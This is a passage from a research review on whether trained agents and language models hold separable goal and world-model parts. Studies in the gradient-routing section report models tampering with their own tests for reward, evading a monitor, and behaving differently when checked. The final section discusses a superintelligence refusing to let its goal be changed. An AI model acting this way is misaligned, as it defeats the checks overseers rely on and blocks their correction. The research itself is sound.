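- Another set, the plan extension kernels, lengthens each stretch by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
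- Where two paths compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one remains.

Further experiments support this account. In a level with two equally good paths, both stayed active when the researchers removed the weights through which the directions suppress each other. When they made the negative activations at a wall positive, the network tried to plan a path through the wall. They also used the account to improve the network, which had trained on boards 10 squares wide and failed on zigzag mazes more than 15 squares wide because the activations faded along a long path. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve these mazes up to 25 squares wide. Four other separately trained networks had similar channels and kernels.

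This explains planning mechanistically, but it is less clear which part is the goal of getting boxes onto targets. Eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, sometimes along with boxes or the agent. Like the channels that track the cheese in the maze network, they record where something is, and recording where the targets are doesn't by itself mark them as places to push boxes.

The weights that start paths at the targets are a better candidate, because they make a target the end of a path. But they also contain information about the world. To start a path for a box moving right, they activate squares to the left of the target, which is correct only because of how pushing works in Sokoban. A direct test would be to edit these weights so that backward paths started from another kind of square, and see whether the agent pushed boxes there.

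Taufeeque and colleagues favour the path activations. They compare these to a value function, which scores each action by the reward it should lead to, because targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it and the agent follows the strongest one. But the activations don't record a path's length, which affected the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so a longer path should have a lower value. The agent still normally takes the shorter path, because that path can be completed in fewer steps and the first complete path suppresses the others.

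They confirmed this by giving the network two partly built paths to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each path lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. "Prefers short paths" is therefore a fair description of what the agent usually does, but the preference is a by-product of how fast plans grow, and no activation or weight represents path length as something to minimize.

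Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but the evidence for a learned goal is weaker if "goal" means a separate part of the network, because what the agent seeks depends jointly on the weights that start paths, the weights that extend them and the competition between them. The account also doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, and 21 channels have no clear interpretation.

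### Matching a network to an algorithm

Taufeeque and colleagues worked upwards from the channels. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether a network implements it. Causal abstraction is a formal way of doing this. It treats the algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another and requires that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

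For a maze agent that takes instructions, the algorithm might have one internal variable, the item to fetch. A researcher would run the agent once with the instruction to fetch cheese and once with the instruction to fetch water, then copy the activations thought to hold the item from the water run into the cheese run. According to the algorithm, the agent should now head for the water in the cheese run's maze. The proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted result is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

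The variable may not sit in any one unit, so the researcher also needs an alignment map. This map converts the activations into new coordinates, one or more of which should hold the variable. Distributed alignment search learns the map by adjusting it to make the swaps succeed as often as possible. The map is usually a rotation, so it can find a variable spread over many units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that if an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, the abstraction carries over to the network rewritten in other coordinates. The similarity transformations that mixed the boat's position and velocity are rewritings of this kind. Causal abstraction is therefore well suited to functional claims, but a mechanistic claim also depends on the map.

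Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
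- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The activations still contain all the information in the input, so a flexible enough map can itself carry out the algorithm. It can compute the algorithm's variable from the activations, then convert the result into activations that produce the required output.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The model has to name the recipient, and the algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names occur. With a flexible map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm with nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training.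 A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

Accuracy dropped from perfect to low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared while the map was learning. Testing a map on new kinds of input is therefore one safeguard. Another is to allow only linear maps, although this assumes that networks store information in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use non-linear representations, but that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

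### Linear maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough, because a linear map can combine a direction that distinguishes two kinds of input with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

Suppose a maze agent ignores its instructions. One of its activations, p, is −2 when the instruction is to fetch cheese and 2 when it is to fetch water, but p affects nothing. Another activation, q, is −1 in both cases, and the agent turns left when q is negative and right when it is positive. A researcher copies the average of p and q from the water run to the cheese run. This raises the average from −1.5 to 0.5 by adding 2 to both activations, which go from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), so the agent turns right. Instructions have no effect on this agent in normal use, yet the edit seems to have replaced the goal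 of fetching cheese with the goal of fetching water.

Sutter and colleagues found such a feature in the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it added two-digit numbers. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they identified a two-dimensional part of the activations that seemed to hold the "carry the one" variable, since swapping it changed the tens digit as expected from the algorithm. But deleting that part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needed it to produce the answer. They acknowledge that language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted component, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't use it.

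For a feature the researchers believed to be real, the one that makes a verb agree in number with its subject, the direction that separated the inputs was close to the direction that steered the output. But the two directions were at right angles in the carry example and in a nonsense task that linked a subject's gender to the verb's number.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues had already described a similar illusion, in which an edit combines a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't make an explanation wrong. They added that people can still use the explanations to predict and control the network. This is a good defence if a researcher only wants control, but it doesn't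 support the claim that the agent normally keeps its goal where the edit was made.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

These problems concern whether a proposed explanation is genuine. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

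There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues used two methods to look for such algorithms in the network.

The first route was to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000. The second route was to choose an algorithm and look for it in the network by swapping activations. The researchers tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

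As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match of the second kind. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, though using more than four functions made no further significant difference. Selecting the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

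These numbers arise partly because the circuit test measures only whether a circuit can do the job alone. A redundant network contains many such circuits, and the one found may not be the one that does the job in the intact network. The second route relies on interventions in the intact network, so redundant circuits can't fully explain its results.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Someone who does need one could combine several kinds of test, or demand that an explanation account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. They acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that the problem might not arise in large ones, but they think anyone who believes this should explain why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid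 circuits in the last few layers alone.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that each network has one true explanation, given by its own internal computations. Both positions can be right, because a network performs only one calculation on each input, but the usual tests may not be strict enough to identify the one description that fits it. In the search for goals, the danger is that a researcher finds a "goal variable" that passes every swap and stops looking for rival accounts that would also pass.

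### Splitting the weights without choosing the parts first

Most of these methods require the researcher to propose a part or an algorithm to look for. Parameter decomposition instead tries to find the parts by splitting up the weights. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for lists of the same length, called components, that add up to it. Braun and colleagues introduced the first such method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They looked in the weights because they reasoned that training stores a network's mechanisms there. A component can involve many units, so the method allows for distributed coding.

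Any list of numbers can be split in countless ways, so the method needs further requirements. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the components must add up to the original network, each one should be simple, and only a few should be needed for any given input. If the components for fetching cheese and fetching water were separate, for instance, the agent should be able to fetch cheese without the water component.

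The first version used a great deal of memory because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq et al., 2025) addresses this by using much simpler pieces, which a researcher can later group into full components. The method also learns to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a language model.

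These methods assume that the network has parts, though not which parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that they couldn't decompose a network without distinct parts for different inputs. This limits what the methods can reveal about goals. The boat network uses all three of its weights for every reading, so the requirement that few components be active gives no reason to separate the effect of the goal from that of the noise. The same is true of any agent that always pursues the same goal. An agent that pursues different goals at different times is a better subject, but a component that is active only when the agent hunts zombies might still hold the skill of hunting them rather than the goal.

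## When separate goal and world-model parts do appear

When a fourth connection feeds the engine's action back into the boat controller's unit, changing the goal changes only the output weight, so the controller comes close to having separate goal and world-model parts. An engineer chose that wiring, but evolution and training can also produce this separation under some conditions.

### Varied goals and scarce wiring

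In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits with four inputs. Each circuit had to report whether exactly one of the first two inputs was true and exactly one of the last two was true. When the task stayed the same, evolution usually produced circuits that worked but had no clear parts. When Kashtan and Alon switched the "and" to "or" and back every 20 generations, the circuits developed one part for each pair of inputs and another that combined the two results. A small change to the combining part was then enough to meet each new goal.

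Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*). They call goals modularly varying when each new goal shares its sub-problems with the earlier ones.

The boat example suggests why these goals favour separate parts. When the weight on position rose from 4 to 9, changing only the output weight made the three-weight network worse, but the network with the fourth connection needed only that change. A process that tries one change at a time will therefore adapt that network more easily.

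Even there, the output weight depends on both the goal and the current. Varying the goal alone therefore favours separating the estimator from the control rule. Storing the cost weights separately would help a network only if something else that affects the control rule, such as the current, also changed often.

Changing goals don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose targets kept alternating. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half the genes had a changing target. An earlier model with two partly overlapping targets did produce modules, but it differed in several ways, including how it represented genes and whether the targets alternated.

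Limits on wiring may also cause networks to develop separate parts. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment in which Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise objects on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel retina. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments. Modular networks evolved when the researchers also selected for fewer connections.

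The retina task suits this pressure because a network can examine each side without any connection to the other. But an agent has to combine its goal and its world model whenever it chooses an action. For the boat, scarce wiring favours the merged network, which has three connections instead of four. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* also finds a limited role for wiring. In its simulations, modularity arose when selection began to favour two patterns of gene activity instead of one. Sparse connections strengthened that modularity, but so did random disturbances to the network's starting state.

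### Training methods that choose the location

Training normally lets every example adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network. The method multiplies the adjustments by masks that depend on the example, and it leaves the calculation from input to output unchanged.

In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. The researchers let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

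In another test, an agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond square and a ghost square. The researchers wanted it to go to the diamond, but they could only sometimes check which square it had reached. The agent's network had two sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that blended their outputs. When the researchers knew which square the agent had reached, only the matching expert learned from that episode. After training, they used the diamond expert alone. With checks on 5% of squares, this expert did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many checks. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost when the researchers could check and to visit it, if it was nearby, when they could not.

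This method can put the pursuit of two different targets in two known parts of a network. But each expert received the whole grid and had to navigate it on its own, so each contained whatever the agent had learned about navigation. The method therefore separated the two targets without separating either goal from a world model.

Later work applies the same idea to language models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined what it learned from biology articles to a reserved set of weights. Deleting those weights removed more knowledge of biology than leaving the biology articles out of training did, for the same loss of other knowledge. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. In experiments with smaller models, less knowledge from unlabelled examples leaked into the other weights as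 model size increased. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses similar masks to move hazardous knowledge in an already trained model into removable experts.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried to confine a behaviour instead of knowledge. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles, where it had to return both a solution and the code that tested that solution. The model could therefore earn full reward by tampering with the test. An automatic monitor detected only the crudest kind of tampering. When the researchers penalised what the monitor caught, the model switched to a kind the monitor missed and used it in about 26% of attempts.

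They then kept the reward unchanged but used flagged attempts to update only a small, removable set of added weights. The model used the crude trick in up to 38% of attempts with these weights in place and almost never cheated without them. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model without the added weights had a solve rate about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

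The removable weights may encode something more general than one trick, because they sometimes led to other kinds of cheating in other environments, but this is weak evidence that they encode a goal of passing tests by any means. The subtler kinds of tampering never became common during training, perhaps because the model already had a trick that worked. Ward and colleagues also warn that skills useful for the intended task may end up in the removable weights and be lost when those weights are removed.

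Gradient routing depends on labels that sort examples by what they should teach. This makes it hard to use for separating a goal from a world model, because a single run through a maze can teach an agent both where the walls are and that cheese is worth reaching. An alternative is to train different parts of a network with different signals.

### Architectures with labelled parts

*Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules*, by Friedrich, Golkar and colleagues, presents such a network as a model of how the brain might control movement. Separate neurons represent the estimated state, the prediction error and the action. Prediction errors train the estimator, while a cost signal trains the output weights, which play the role of −K. In simulations with delayed and noisy readings, the network's costs were not far above those of the optimal LQG controller.

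The estimator here only estimates. But the cost reaches the network from outside as a single number at each moment, and the network keeps only the resulting gain. As with the boat, that gain depends on both the cost and how the controlled system moves. After training, no neuron or weight records the cost function.

Other designs train several parts with the same signals. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games, plans with a learned model. One part converts the current position into a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes this list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and the reward. A third part predicts the value of the position and the moves worth considering. A tree search then combines these predictions. Training penalises errors in the predicted rewards, values and moves, but it doesn't require the numbers to describe the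 board.

The dynamics function therefore predicts both what will happen next and the reward, which is part of the goal. Its training also follows a principle called value equivalence. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that a value-equivalent model only has to be accurate about what matters for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how useful this model is for anything else. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The model's predictions were accurate for short sequences of actions, but less so for longer ones and for actions the agent was unlikely to take. On the first two tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same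 agents learned later.

The researchers then removed the learned policy's guidance, so that the search treated all moves as equally promising, and replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model. Planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much worse than planning with the true rules. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, also found that the model became less accurate over longer simulations, but that planning corrected many of its errors. The model works well enough with MuZero's own policy, but a researcher who gave the search a new goal could not rely on it.

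The simulated arm in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* had no part labelled as a world model, but researchers extracted a model from it that also worked for goals increasingly unlike the arm's training goals. These included two goals that no weighted combination of the arm's learned values could have handled. An agent without a labelled world model may therefore have learned something more general than a labelled world model, which may be narrow.

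An agent's memory can also depend on its goal. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to find treasure in a T-shaped maze. A sign at the start showed which way to turn at the far end. They measured how much information each network's memory carried about the belief, the probability distribution over states that an ideal observer would have. In a maze with a 50-square corridor, the maximum was about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 achieved the highest score.

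Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the memory came to carry more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. With four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. Their measure detects information in any form, so it does not show that the network stores a belief in a readable format.

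More recent designs supply the belief explicitly. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives its agents a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of possible states, and compares ways of summarising these states for the policy on eight tasks. The summaries that best preserved the belief were not always the best for control. Pretraining a summary on task-specific information helped a great deal when the summary captured what the decision depended on, but could do harm when it discarded uncertainty that the agent needed to seek information. So even when the goal plays no part in estimating the belief, it may affect how the belief is summarised for the policy.

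*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a recurrent network whose policy reads two sets of numbers, one for an estimate and one for its uncertainty. The design fixes where these numbers are, but training determines whether they work as an estimate and its uncertainty.

In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained agents on a task that macaques also perform, steering towards a target that disappears after 0.3 seconds. Some agents had a single recurrent module, while the modular agents had a recurrent module followed by one without memory. Because tracking position requires memory, only the first module of a modular agent could compute an accurate belief about its position. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confine the choice of action to the second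 module, since training adjusted both together.

Modular agents learned to update their beliefs more accurately. They also coped immediately when the researchers changed the joystick's sensitivity or pushed them off course, while less specialised agents did worse. This is good evidence that a suitable division helps an agent generalise. However, the first module had to remember the target's location as well as the agent's own position, so the division was between memory and action.

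### The brain as an older test case

In 2008, Reza Shadmehr and John Krakauer matched the parts of optimal control to parts of the brain. They proposed that the cerebellum predicts the sensory results of a movement and that the parietal cortex combines these predictions with sensation to estimate the body's state. In their account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, supply the expected costs and rewards, and the motor areas of the cortex turn all this into movement commands.

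Their evidence came largely from patients. People with cerebellar degeneration have difficulty learning to reach while a robot arm pushes their hand in a predictable way. People with Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, learn this about as well as healthy people. One patient with parietal damage lost track of her arm within seconds when she couldn't see it. People with Parkinson's disease, which deprives the basal ganglia of dopamine, can reach as accurately as others at normal speeds but are less inclined to move fast, as if they were more sensitive to effort.

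Experiments on healthy people give some support to the cerebellum's role. Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, used magnetic pulses to disturb the cerebellum as people broke off a slow movement to reach for a target. The errors were consistent with reaches planned from where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier, as one would expect if the brain had lost its prediction and had to rely on delayed sensation. But Miall and colleagues concluded that the cerebellum helps to estimate the state, a job that Shadmehr and Krakauer assigned to the parietal cortex. It is hard to tell from disturbing one region whether that region makes the prediction or uses it.

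*The contribution of the basal ganglia and cerebellum to motor learning* reviews simulations that model each region as a separate part. Switching off learning in the simulated basal ganglia led to erratic movements, somewhat like the crude adaptation of Parkinson's patients. In another model, damage to the simulated cerebellum reproduced effects seen in people with cerebellar ataxia. The agreement is encouraging but limited, because the modellers had assigned each part its function in advance.

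Other findings make it harder to give each region one job. *Out of control* notes that damage to the circuits linking the frontal cortex and basal ganglia impairs movement, planning, emotional control and motivation. This might mean that parallel circuits perform a similar operation on different material, in which case "cost" describes only part of what they do. In *Consensus Paper*, 18 contributors agree that researchers should study the cerebellum together with the cortex and basal ganglia, and some emphasise direct connections between the cerebellum and basal ganglia. *Cerebellar state estimation enables resilient coupling across behavioural domains* (Palacios, Chadderton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the cerebellum mainly estimates how different states affect one another and uses these estimates to coordinate activity elsewhere.

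*Interference between Flexible and Adaptive Reaching Control* tests the division between goal and world model through behaviour. In optimal control theory, a change in the target's shape alters the cost function, while adapting to a new force alters the model of the arm. The experiments found interference between the two, although they should involve different parameters. Some of it had another cause, because people adapted less when the experimenters added sudden loads to the force they were learning. Even an ideal controller that stores its cost and its model separately has to combine them in the gain K, so interference there would not show that they were stored together.

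### Goals that arrive as text

A language-model agent's goal seems easy to locate, because the user's instruction is part of its input. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a program around the model, called the runtime, that writes the prompt, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. The runtime may also determine which actions are allowed, what counts as success and when to stop, so some of what directs the system is outside the model. The paper contrasts this with brains, which it describes as having no functional separation between the parts that predict and those that control muscles and store memories.

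The instruction in the prompt is easy to find and replace, but the model may not follow it. In Ward and colleagues' puzzles, the prompt asked for a correct solution, while training had taught the model to tamper with the test. That tendency was in the weights, and removing some of those weights greatly reduced it without changing the prompt.

Another of their experiments had the opposite result. They trained the larger Qwen3-32B on records of programming tasks, some of which included cheating, and again confined what it learned from the labelled cheating to removable weights. They then removed those weights and explicitly told the model to subvert the tasks. It cheated on none of 99 new tasks, whereas the model without this training cheated on about 30% of them. Ward and colleagues note that this disobedience may be undesirable. It also means that anyone looking for a model's goal can't assume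 that an explicit instruction directs its behaviour.

Decoding the instruction from the activations would not show that the model will follow it, since a model could represent a request that it was going to refuse. The researcher also has to find out what makes the model accept some instructions and not others. That disposition may not be written in the prompt or stored in any one place in the weights.

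### Expectations for advanced systems

John Wentworth's 2022 proposal, "retarget the search", assumes that advanced AI systems will solve problems with a general search process that takes a goal as input. He expects this because a capable system must keep setting new sub-goals. Researchers would find the search process and the system's internal concept of what people want, then make that concept the search's target.

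The argument resembles the explanation for modularity in Kashtan and Alon's circuits. A system that works through a series of sub-goals can reuse the same knowledge of the world for each one. If one search process handles them all, it needs a way to receive the current sub-goal. But the final goal may still not be replaceable, because the system could pass sub-goals to its search through an identifiable input while choosing them by habits spread throughout its weights. So far the evidence from trained agents is mixed. The Sokoban network plans but has its targets built into the planning weights, and Bush found no redirectable long-range planning in the Craftax agent.

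*Finding Goals in the World Model*, written by researchers in a programme under Wentworth, proposes a system with a built-in search, so it doesn't rely on a learned one. The system would train a world model only to predict observations, infer a person's utility function from that model, and then search for actions that score well by that function. The utility function would be a separate component, so engineers could replace it.

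One objection discussed in the proposal is that a system trained as a whole, with closely integrated parts, might reach high capability first. The proposal's answer is that separate parts may need less data, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest. But the built-in search would also use learned shortcuts, trained to predict its results. Since those results depend on the utility function, the shortcuts would come to depend on it, and might continue to favour the old goal after engineers replaced it. One of the researchers later came to expect that the core of intelligence would be a powerful search learned inside a system trained as a whole, which would remove the advantage of building the search in.

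Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, expects that the first artificial minds will by default be a tangle of poorly connected mechanisms, with no distinct goal that the rest of the system serves. Such a mind's eventual behavior would depend on how it resolved its internal conflicts as it reflected on them. Soares therefore thinks that making an AI stably pursue any chosen goal is a large part of the problem, separate from choosing the goal.

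He does expect a fully developed superintelligence to behave as though it had a particular goal, and he guesses that its goal and world model would also be cleanly separated internally. But by then it would not let anyone change the goal. If he is right, Wentworth's method would require training or design to produce a replaceable goal much earlier than one would otherwise appear.
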